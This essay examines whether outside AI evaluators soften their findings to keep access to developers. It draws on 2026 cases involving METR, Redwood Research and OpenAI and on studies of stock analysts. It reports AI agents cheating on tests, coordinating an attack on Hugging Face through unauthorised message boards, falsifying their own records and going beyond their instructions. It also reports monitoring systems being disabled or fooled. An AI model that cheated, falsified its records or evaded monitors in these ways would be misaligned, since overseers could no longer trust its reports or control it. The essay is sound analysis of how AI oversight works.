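Evaluators who work inside a developer need its employees to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response to the attack.

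Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their communication with outside evaluators. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

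*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a statement in which Korbak wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He added that he believed he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, telling her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that she once needed this access for her work and later couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

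OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It says an investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It also told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders have little evidence to check either account against.

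Both accounts could be partly right. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator may pass on more than company policy allows, particularly if the policy is unclear. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that clear rules would be an early test of OpenAI's intentions, and that the company also has to convince its remaining staff that working with outsiders won't harm their careers.

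The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, an evaluator could keep its formal access but get much more cautious answers. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for pulling back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

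### Has a developer punished an unfavourable report?

None of these episodes is a documented case of a developer withdrawing an evaluator's access because of an unfavourable report. In several, the developer gave access after the evaluator had criticised it. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access from August 2026, after METR had published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March and warned of possible rogue deployments in May. OpenAI gave METR access in July after the same warning. It signed a further agreement in November, after METR and Redwood Research had criticised it twice more, over the Hugging Face attack and its internal monitoring.

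This makes five times that a developer received an unwelcome report and later gave METR more access. If a developer had probability r of withdrawing access after each such report, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no withdrawals in five cases would be (1 − r)⁵.

| Chance of withdrawal after each report (r) | Chance of seeing none in five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 59% |

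The record is therefore strong evidence against the idea that developers usually retaliate, but only weak evidence against a one-in-ten risk of retaliation, which was enough to make softening worthwhile in the earlier illustration. All five cases also involve METR, which is unusually well known, and developers might be less patient with a smaller evaluator.

The five reports may not be a fair sample of criticism either. If evaluators leave out whatever they expect a developer to punish, the developer never has to punish them, and the record looks the same as if the developer were tolerant. OpenAI received a full 61-page report on its monitoring, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. OpenAI therefore had a chance to limit the criticism before the public read it.

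A report can also alarm safety researchers without being bad for the company. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, and some investors would have taken the finding as good news. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His reply is little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a report that frightened its investors.

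Developers often have ordinary reasons for restricting access. A launch date may leave only a few days for testing, and computing power is expensive. Reuters reported that companies also worry evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Leaked details of a weakness in a monitoring system can be dangerous.

The timing of a cut in access and the treatment of other evaluators can help distinguish retaliation from other reasons. If a developer shortens testing for everyone before a rushed launch, it probably isn't punishing one organisation for its last report. The complaints of July 2026 seem to fit this pattern, since they came from several testers. Retaliation would be more likely if one evaluator lost access soon after a critical report while others kept theirs, and if the developer didn't apply its stated reason to the others. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison because the contracts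 are rarely public, as Brundage and colleagues found. METR's narrower assignment at OpenAI could reflect security concerns, limited staff time or annoyance at its earlier reports, and the published terms don't show which.

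## What do evaluators and developers gain from being named together at a launch?

When a developer releases a model, it often names the outside organisations that tested it, usually in the system card. The evaluator gets publicity, and the developer can show that outsiders have examined the model. An evaluator can have access without this recognition, or recognition without access. Four red-teaming organisations, which try to break a model's safeguards, tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month before its launch. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls their access unprecedented but doesn't name them. Cybench's creators got recognition without access. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, has noted that the UK and US government institutes used Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

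### What an evaluator gains

The best documented gain is press coverage. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, it found that the model cheated unusually often, such as by exploiting faults in the test software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with that finding. A month later, eWeek was still covering it in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). R&D World introduced METR as "the independent evaluator OpenAI brought in before launch", and the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported SecureBio's biology scores alongside METR's result. METR had published its own report on June 26, about two weeks before the date on the system card. It probably got the coverage more because it tested a model that reporters were already writing about than because OpenAI mentioned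 it.

The effect on donors is only partly documented. Open Philanthropy counted it as progress when tests built with its grants were used on unreleased frontier models. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, notes in its account of a grant to the research organisation FAR.AI that Gemini's compliance on topics in manipulation evaluations fell by more than 50 percentage points. METR lists its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol among its outputs in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Funders evidently care whether an evaluator's work reaches frontier models, but none of this links a donation to a mention in a system card. METR's large fundraising total for 2026 doesn't establish that link either, because METR published a great deal that year.

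Evaluators also influence policy, though it is hard to tell how much of that influence comes from recognition rather than expertise. The government institutes used METR's tasks and Cybench, perhaps simply because they thought they were good. A record of named assessments could help an organisation win official status under California's SB 813. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the law asks organisations applying to be verification bodies to demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. This benefit is an inference, as is the idea that being named attracts recruits. The second seems plausible because researchers who want to study unreleased models will look for employers with access to them.

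### What a developer gains

Developers are open about what they hope to gain. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, writes that outside assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". An evaluator can look at confidential evidence and publish a conclusion about it, which *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* calls "laundering private evidence into sharable conclusions". This is useful because readers can't examine the evidence themselves, but for the same reason they have to trust the evaluator.

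In a 2025 survey by Fathom, which Kalkar and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans said they would entrust the development of AI guardrails to independent subject matter experts. Fathom promotes independent verification, so it has an interest in the result. The survey also doesn't show that an evaluator's name in a system card makes customers or regulators trust a model more, so that effect remains an inference.

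### GPT-4 and METR's correction

Readers can infer more from an evaluator's name than the developer claims. In the GPT-4 system card of March 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had given early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR's team then worked. OpenAI stated plainly that ARC had tested several early versions but not the final model, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks). OpenAI concluded that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge GPT-4's risky capabilities.

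Some readers nevertheless came to see METR as an auditor, and in 2024 METR published a correction. It wrote that it had audited neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude, and that it had never meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected the findings to inform the decision to release. (The account that its team published in March 2023 presumably had the companies' consent.)

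METR later explained that it had wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the developers and would tell the public about anything really concerning. It also wanted to avoid accidentally "safety-washing", or making a company look safer than it is.

OpenAI had described ARC's work accurately, so a developer can apparently gain the appearance of outside approval without making a misleading statement. The evaluator is then left to correct that impression, which METR did at least nine months after the launch.

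### Which evaluators developers name

The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, about seven per card, to the organisations behind them and those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. Others ran the remaining 166 or so, just over two per card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from the developers they help to evaluate.

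The study also measures whether the funding is concentrated. Chance alone would make it somewhat uneven. If 20 grants were assigned at random to ten funders, the odds of each funder making exactly two would be about 1 in 42,000. The study therefore compares the actual concentration with what random allocation would produce, and finds it significantly higher. The money comes mostly from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

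Funding can easily be more concentrated than random allocation would make it, though. Few donors are interested in testing frontier AI and few organisations can do it, so the funding would probably look concentrated even if nobody used it as leverage. A map of funders also can't show whether any evaluator softened a finding.

A count of evaluations also shows little about what they cover. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) found that general capability evaluations are widespread, while assessments of subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact are uneven. Evaluators that work on those subjects may be less likely to be named at a launch, however good their work is.

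The mapping study can include only what the organisations disclose. Nobody could trace OpenAI's four unnamed red-teaming organisations to their funders. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships to safeguard auditors' independence, but readers can't look up an unnamed assessor's disclosures or ask it whether the developer summarised its work fairly. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard format for reporting evaluations, includes the auditor's identity among six types of information that readers need. Anonymity removes the publicity a tester might gain by softening its findings, but also the risk to its public reputation.

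### METR's report on GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's summary of it

Even when a developer names an evaluator, its account of the evaluator's work may differ from the evaluator's own. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The table compares METR's report with OpenAI's summary in the system card.

| Subject | METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
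|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Detected rate higher than for any public model METR had tested on the same agent software | "Unusually high" detected rate |
| Time horizon | 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, over 270 hours if cheating counts as success | No figures, but states that METR didn't consider the result robust |
| Explanation of the cheating | The model's own tendencies, with prompts and task wording as possible influences | May reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence |
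| Basis for judging that the model wouldn't fully automate AI research | Test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities | Other evaluation results and OpenAI's incident reports |
| Reassurance | Catching this misbehaviour suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse | Omitted |
| Warning | Future models that misbehave less may have learned to evade detection | Omitted |
| Independence | METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post | Omitted |

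OpenAI's summary included the most embarrassing point, that its model's cheating had spoiled the measurement, and linked to METR's full report. The missing figures matter little because METR considered none of them reliable. OpenAI left out METR's praise as well as its warning, so wanting to look good doesn't fully explain the omissions. It may have wanted a short summary.

OpenAI's summary leaves out METR's note on independence, and that omission matters more. METR told readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", a caution similar to the one it gave about GPT-4. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary could again mistake the evaluation for that kind of oversight. A hurried reader might not learn of the cheating at all, because the card opens with the six "most important things to know" about the models, none of which mentions METR or cheating.

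OpenAI was candid about some other outside results. It reported that UK AISI had found ways past the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing so far and expected further testing to find more. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, and included Apollo Research's warning that the newer model might be just as aware of the tests but show it less.

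### Does recognition soften findings?

A mention at a launch mainly rewards an evaluator for taking part. OpenAI named METR and UK AISI alongside results that reflected poorly on the company, and Accenture got press coverage when Anthropic chose it, before its evaluators had reported anything. If developers name evaluators regardless of what the evaluators find, wanting publicity gives an evaluator no reason to soften its current report.

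The developer, however, chooses whom to invite to the next launch. Charnock and colleagues quote safety frameworks in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that working with the same red-teamers over many launches saves them from starting from scratch each time. That is a sensible reason for repeat invitations, but an evaluator that stops receiving them loses future mentions.

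*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* takes the criticism further and argues that evaluators' incentives sometimes lead them to side with AI companies against regulation. It says that evaluations can prevent harm only if the law requires audits and action on the results, and that no such law exists. The last claim is now too sweeping, since Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. But until such laws take effect, an evaluator's importance depends heavily on developers choosing to use its work.

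But blunt findings can also raise an evaluator's standing. An evaluator that never found anything wrong would have trouble convincing donors and officials that they needed it. METR would probably have received less attention if GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved well and produced an ordinary score. In September 2026, UK AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victim relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

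The earlier illustration can be extended to compare these effects. Let M be the value of the future mentions that an evaluator would lose along with its access, and let P be the extra attention that a blunt report brings now. As before, Δp is the added chance of losing access after a blunt report. Recognition then favours softening only if

Δp·M > P

With Δp at 0.10, the future mentions have to be worth more than ten times the extra attention. An evaluator that valued each mention at 3 and the extra attention at 2 would need to expect at least seven more launches. These numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that evaluators are most exposed when P is small relative to the value of a mention. P is close to zero for an evaluator that can't publish its own report, because the developer writes the only public account of its work. P may also be small for a little-known evaluator whose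 reports the press ignores, while a mention by OpenAI or Google could make it well known. METR is in a much stronger position on both counts.

Press attention can also make findings seem more alarming than they are. METR had compared GPT-5.6 Sol only with public models that it had tested using one particular agent software, and it cautioned that prompts could affect the cheating rate. The Decoder reported in its headline that the model cheats "more than any model before it". An evaluator that wanted press coverage might be tempted to leave out such qualifications itself.

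METR's report shows little sign of that temptation, and some readers thought it leaned the other way. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observed that METR used "a solid chunk" of a brief summary to reassure readers about OpenAI. Although a suspicious reader could call this softening, METR gave a reason for the praise that others can assess and placed a warning beside it. OpenAI didn't repeat the praise in its own summary, so if METR included it to win a more flattering mention in the system card, the attempt failed.

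## What have evaluators said about the effect of access on their own reports?

In two reports published in 2026, METR wrote that its need to stay on good terms with developers had influenced its decisions, and it stood by its conclusions both times. Without such disclosures, outsiders can usually only guess why a report seems suspiciously gentle. Later in 2026, METR and Redwood Research published a short summary of a much longer report that only OpenAI received.

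### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Most outside assessments cover a single model that is about to launch. METR instead assessed the companies, and designed an exercise it could repeat periodically, whether or not a launch was coming up.

The companies gave METR access to their internal models and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public text, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, either for accuracy or to add information. METR called this arrangement a meaningful improvement because it had previously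 had to submit some reports to companies for approval.

The companies still kept a good deal of control. Until a company approved the release of some of its non-public information, it could leave the project for any reason without the public finding out (a silent exit). METR prepared the private reports before that approval, so a company could presumably read METR's criticisms before deciding whether to stay.

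The four companies named in the report evidently stayed. Nothing suggests that a fifth took part and left, but readers couldn't tell if one had. In that case, METR's conclusions about the industry would rest on the companies most comfortable with scrutiny.

A company's option to leave silently can also affect a report even if the company stays. Suppose METR and a company disagree about an embarrassing detail before the company has approved anything. If METR insists on publishing the detail, it may lose everything else it hoped to publish about the company. The company would lose much less by leaving, because nobody would know it had taken part.

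Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It also disclosed that the public version omits some interesting details that supported its main claims, without marking where they had been.

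That opening statement is useful, but it covers only METR's conclusions, which were about the industry as a whole. A reader with a different question might need the information that METR thought unimportant. For example, a bank choosing between two suppliers would want to know which one monitors its agents better.

### What METR admitted about the report

METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the report. It had affected the design of the project, including the decision to offer a silent exit, and smaller judgements such as which redactions to contest, where METR said it had set "a relatively high bar" before pushing back. It said it had also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the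 companies on capabilities or safety.

The omitted claims are the hardest of these to judge. A careful evaluator should leave out a weak claim that has little to do with its subject, whoever the claim might embarrass. The omission matters if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. Suppose an evaluator has ten minor favourable observations about a company and ten unfavourable ones, and half of each group are hard to defend. If it holds both groups to the same standard, it publishes five of each. If it holds only the unfavourable ones to that standard, it publishes ten favourable and five unfavourable. Readers would then get too good an impression of the company, even if everything published were true.

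METR does not say how it treated flattering claims of the same quality, how many unflattering claims it left out, or which companies those claims concerned. The omissions would hardly matter if there were only two among dozens of published criticisms, but they might if there were twenty.

METR may have had good reasons to avoid comparing the four companies, but this choice had a clearer downside because it left the weakest company under no particular public pressure to improve.

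METR stood by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations". It added that future assessments, by METR or anyone else, should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

These admissions are in a footnote to a sentence that thanks the companies partly for allowing more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had. In its progress report for March to June 2026, written for its supporters, METR claims that no earlier outside study had examined the catastrophic risks of developing AI as rigorously as the Frontier Risk Report did, and says the depth of access let it put limits on the risk without the caveats that previous projects needed. METR wasn't hiding anything, since the progress report links to the full document, but a donor who read only the progress report wouldn't learn that companies could have left silently or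 that METR had been reluctant to contest redactions.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was under contract to METR.

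METR published its own outline of what outside investigators should ask after such an incident one day before the agreement with OpenAI. The agreement was narrower and set seven questions, six of which resembled questions in METR's outline. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The investigators answered that it had, because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was sensible, though OpenAI may also have welcomed an answer that put part of the blame on the test.

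The agreement left out several of METR's other questions. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13. By its own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after July 13.

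The extension from two days to six mattered because the investigators didn't have most of the relevant records until the last visit.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Unknown, and too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5 and 6 | The same set of about 285 | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack, by OpenAI's estimate |
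| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 in total | A little over 90% of activity on the agents' main message board |

After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data but said they were happy to continue with what they had if they could clearly describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that gathering everything would take substantial extra time. During the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing by looking for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack. They found only three of those agents in their transcripts and told OpenAI that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, confirmed that most of the activity was missing, and invited the investigators back to see a much fuller set of data.

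With the fuller set, the investigators could work out the order of events and the purpose of the agents' larger projects. They also found that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. If they had published after the second visit, their report would have missed this, even if everything in it had been correct.

The investigators may have had some leverage of their own. They were free to tell readers that their data was incomplete, and a report with that warning at the top would have been worth less to OpenAI, so OpenAI may have had a reason to supply the missing data. It may also just have needed two more weeks to collect the records, as its earlier reply suggests.

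### Redactions and edits to the Hugging Face report

The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. If they couldn't agree on how to describe an important one, the statement at the front of the report would indicate this. That statement reports no such disagreement.

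Readers of the public report can see roughly where many of the redactions are. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The investigators therefore paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. They also noted where OpenAI had removed some context about how it had trained the model behind most of the attack.

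OpenAI's influence on the rest of the text is harder to trace. OpenAI gave four rounds of comments between August 2 and August 24, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, but they don't list these changes. Some probably improved the report, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems far better than visiting investigators could. But a change of emphasis can also make an awkward finding less prominent, and readers can't tell whether any of these changes did that.

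In a footnote, the investigators made the same point as the Frontier Risk Report, that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They also didn't want to discourage companies from volunteering information about serious incidents. They were aware that their report might lead developers not to invite outside researchers next time, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

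This second worry is whether companies will give any outsiders access, so a promise of continued access for METR alone would not remove it.

The investigators stood by their "substantive claims and conclusions about the questions in scope". The phrase "in scope" limits their denial considerably, because most of what the agreement left out concerned OpenAI's own conduct, such as whether its safeguards had been adequate and whether its planned remedies would work. The investigators could answer all seven questions honestly without judging the safeguards or the remedies.

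The tools a developer supplies can make a report milder, even when the investigators don't wish to please anyone. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing from the company in six days. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The AI agents that did much of the analysis ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worried that its summaries might be too charitable.

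One investigator also wrote about the incident separately, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one. The post states that these are personal views, not those of the writer's employer or fellow investigators. Its stronger language isn't evidence that OpenAI toned down the report, since three people writing for two organisations will usually settle on drier language than one person writing alone. But it does suggest that an official report may not express everything its writers believe about how serious their findings are.

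### The review of OpenAI's internal monitoring

METR and Redwood Research had another project at OpenAI at the same time. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe the three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its own agents. The two researchers could examine code, documentation and details of how the company had set up the monitoring, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

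The evaluators' 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. In it, they mainly estimated how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and considered whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. The public received only a broad summary in October, which OpenAI could redact. According to CNA, the evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions independently, unlike in some previous evaluations, but they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

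This last term makes the monitoring summary harder to interpret than the Hugging Face report, which shows many of the places where OpenAI removed or limited something. If the summary doesn't mention a subject, readers can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing, whether they thought it unimportant, or whether OpenAI removed it.

The evaluators were open about these limits. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that they said the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. There were also good security reasons for keeping the details private. The evaluators published 72 days after they finished the tests, which would have given OpenAI time to fix the vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but they hadn't verified this.

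But security can't explain all the differences in the terms. OpenAI agreed to the Hugging Face investigation about a week after the monitoring review began. So for part of that summer, the same two organisations were working under two sets of rules at OpenAI, and could describe redactions more freely in one project than in the other. In October, OpenAI told Reuters that its standard practice is to let evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions. The monitoring review doesn't seem to have followed that practice, perhaps because the parties had settled the review's terms before OpenAI adopted the practice.

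METR's earlier work at Anthropic suggests that evaluators can publish more detail after a first summary. After a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, Anthropic received a 26-page report. Only some METR staff saw it, in a redacted version (METR, 2026). Two months later, METR published more detailed findings from the exercise in the Frontier Risk Report. The researcher had disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort, although METR thought that current AI models would find this very hard. OpenAI's 61 pages could become public in a similar way, but outsiders can't count on it.

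### Unfavourable findings that evaluators published anyway

The admissions are less troubling because access-dependent evaluators have also published many findings unfavorable to developers. The Frontier Risk Report found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions, and that companies' monitoring varied in quality. It also found that agents couldn't yet make a rogue deployment very hard to shut down, but METR expected this to become more plausible within months.

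METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at an unusually high rate, in a post that OpenAI could have refused to approve. A publication veto evidently doesn't always suppress bad news, although OpenAI had little to gain by using it here, since its own system card also described the cheating.

The Hugging Face report was embarrassing for OpenAI in a different way. It described about 1,200 agents communicating on a message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joining an attack on another company. METR says its president, Chris Painter, later gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate, on September 30, which he would probably not have done if METR were mainly concerned with avoiding offence to OpenAI.

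Government evaluators have also published unwelcome results. UK AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and it has published an incident report about agents taking unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite that incident report as evidence that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too. A developer would risk more by shutting out a government institute than by shutting out a small nonprofit, so UK AISI's candour is weaker evidence of what a small nonprofit would dare to publish.

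In their published criticism, evaluators have described in detail how AI models behave, such as how they cheated or coordinated an attack, but have revealed much less about how well any particular company did its job. METR avoided comparing the four developers in the Frontier Risk Report, the Hugging Face agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and remedies, and the 61 pages on its monitoring stayed private. Unlike a finding that a company ignored warnings, a finding that a model misbehaved can reflect well on the developer, because it shows that the company allowed outsiders to look.

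This pattern is consistent with evaluators softening their reports for fear of losing access, but it doesn't establish that they do. It could also arise because models are easier to test than management, and because details of a company's defences are more dangerous to publish than examples of a model's behaviour. There are also exceptions to the pattern, including the details METR published about Anthropic's monitoring.

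### Can outsiders check the denials?

METR's admissions deserve more confidence than its denials. An evaluator has little reason to invent an account of giving way on redactions, which would make its work look less independent, but it has strong reason to say that the redactions did not affect its conclusions. Readers do tend to trust an organisation that admits small faults, which gives it some reason to admit them, but METR's admissions are specific enough that they are probably true.

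The denials may well be true too, but they cover less than they may seem to. Standing by a conclusion means saying that the evidence supports it. METR did not claim that an evaluator with nothing to lose would have written the same report. Such an evaluator might have reached the same view of rogue deployments and also named the company most exposed to them. That report would also be accurate, but much less comfortable for the companies.

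The effects METR has admitted also differ in kind. When it chose not to contest a redaction, the public lost information that a company had already decided to withhold, whereas when it avoided comparisons, it withheld its own judgement. METR has not admitted to reaching a false conclusion, which would be worse than either. Its statements establish at most that access affected what it disclosed, how it wrote, and how it set up the work.

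To check whether the effect stopped there, an outsider would need the private reports, the earlier drafts and the correspondence about redactions. They could then, for example, compare the private Hugging Face report with the public one to see whether OpenAI's comments on tone had made the harshest findings less prominent. METR and the developers hold these documents, most of which contain confidential information. No outsider has published such a comparison for any of the three projects.

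The evidence also comes almost entirely from METR and its partner, Redwood Research, which are established enough to be frank about their compromises. An evaluator with one client and no savings might make larger compromises without disclosing them.

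## Does fear of losing access bias judgement as much as fear of losing fees?

Nobody has measured how much dependence on access softens AI evaluators' reports, but researchers have studied a similar dependence among stock analysts. These analysts work for brokerages and investment banks, where they forecast companies' earnings and advise investors to buy, hold or sell the shares. They learn a good deal from talking to company managers, and many of their employers also earn banking fees from the same companies.

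The research suggests that managers gave friendly analysts better access, and that some analysts skewed their forecasts to get it, even at firms that did no investment banking. It doesn't establish that access biases judgement as much as fees do, mainly because studies of access and studies of fees measured different things.

### What friendly analysts gained

Private conversations between managers and analysts leave no public record, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, used forecast accuracy as an indirect sign of access. They reasoned that an analyst who hears more from managers should forecast earnings better than rivals. They compared analysts' relative accuracy before and after each new recommendation, using roughly 20,000 recommendations issued between September 1993 and June 2002. Relative accuracy increased more for analysts who issued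 more favourable recommendations than for those who issued less favourable ones. Matsumoto said in the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006) that managers could shut out critics by barring them from meetings, cancelling appointments or not returning their calls.

This evidence is about managers' behaviour and doesn't show that analysts changed their opinions to please them. There is also an innocent explanation, since an analyst who has studied a company closely might both come to like it and forecast its earnings well.

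Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, came closer to measuring bias itself. They looked for analysts whose first earnings forecast for the year was too high and whose last was at or below actual earnings. Managers have good reasons to like this pattern, because the early optimism supports the share price and the company can then beat the low final forecast. Executives can usually sell their own shares only after an earnings announcement, when beating the forecast has pushed the price up.

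The annual sample contained 228,904 observations from 1983 to mid-2000, each covering one analyst, one company and one year. About 26% fitted the pattern. Ke and Yu ranked the accuracy of each analyst's last forecast against those of others following the same company, on a scale from 0 to 100. Analysts who followed the pattern scored about 6.5 points higher than the rest, after allowing for their experience, the timing of their forecasts and other differences.

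These analysts were also more likely to keep their jobs. On average, 15% of analysts lost their jobs each year. An analyst who used the pattern for an additional 25% of the companies they followed was about one percentage point less likely to lose their job. The difference was about 1.5 points for analysts whose companies had heavy insider selling and hard-to-predict earnings, where managers' goodwill should matter most.

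Analysts whose forecasts went from too high to slightly too low were more accurate than those whose forecasts went from too low to too high. Both groups' forecasts passed through the true figure, which would tend to leave them close to it even without a manager's help, so this tendency alone doesn't explain the difference. The result on jobs is weaker because Ke and Yu counted analysts as fired if they moved from a large brokerage to a small one or disappeared from the forecast database, and some of them had probably left for better jobs. Ke and Yu also caution that they document only associations.

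### Who gets to ask questions

Managers can also favour some analysts in public. Most listed companies hold a conference call each quarter to present their earnings and take questions. Mayew (2008) analysed transcripts of these calls in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*. The more favourable an analyst's recommendation, the more likely the analyst was to ask a question. Downgrading the company reduced an analyst's chances, unless the analyst was especially prestigious.

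*Playing Favorites* (Cohen, Lou and Malloy, 2013, revised 2016), a working paper, confirmed the main result on a much larger set of American calls from 2003 to 2015. Mayew's calls date from 2002 to 2005, according to the paper's 2025 version. Companies took questions from fewer than four of the ten or so analysts who covered them. Analysts rate shares on a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and each step up raised an analyst's chance of speaking by about six percentage points, from an average of 38%. Calls in Britain, Canada, France and Japan showed a similar but smaller tendency.

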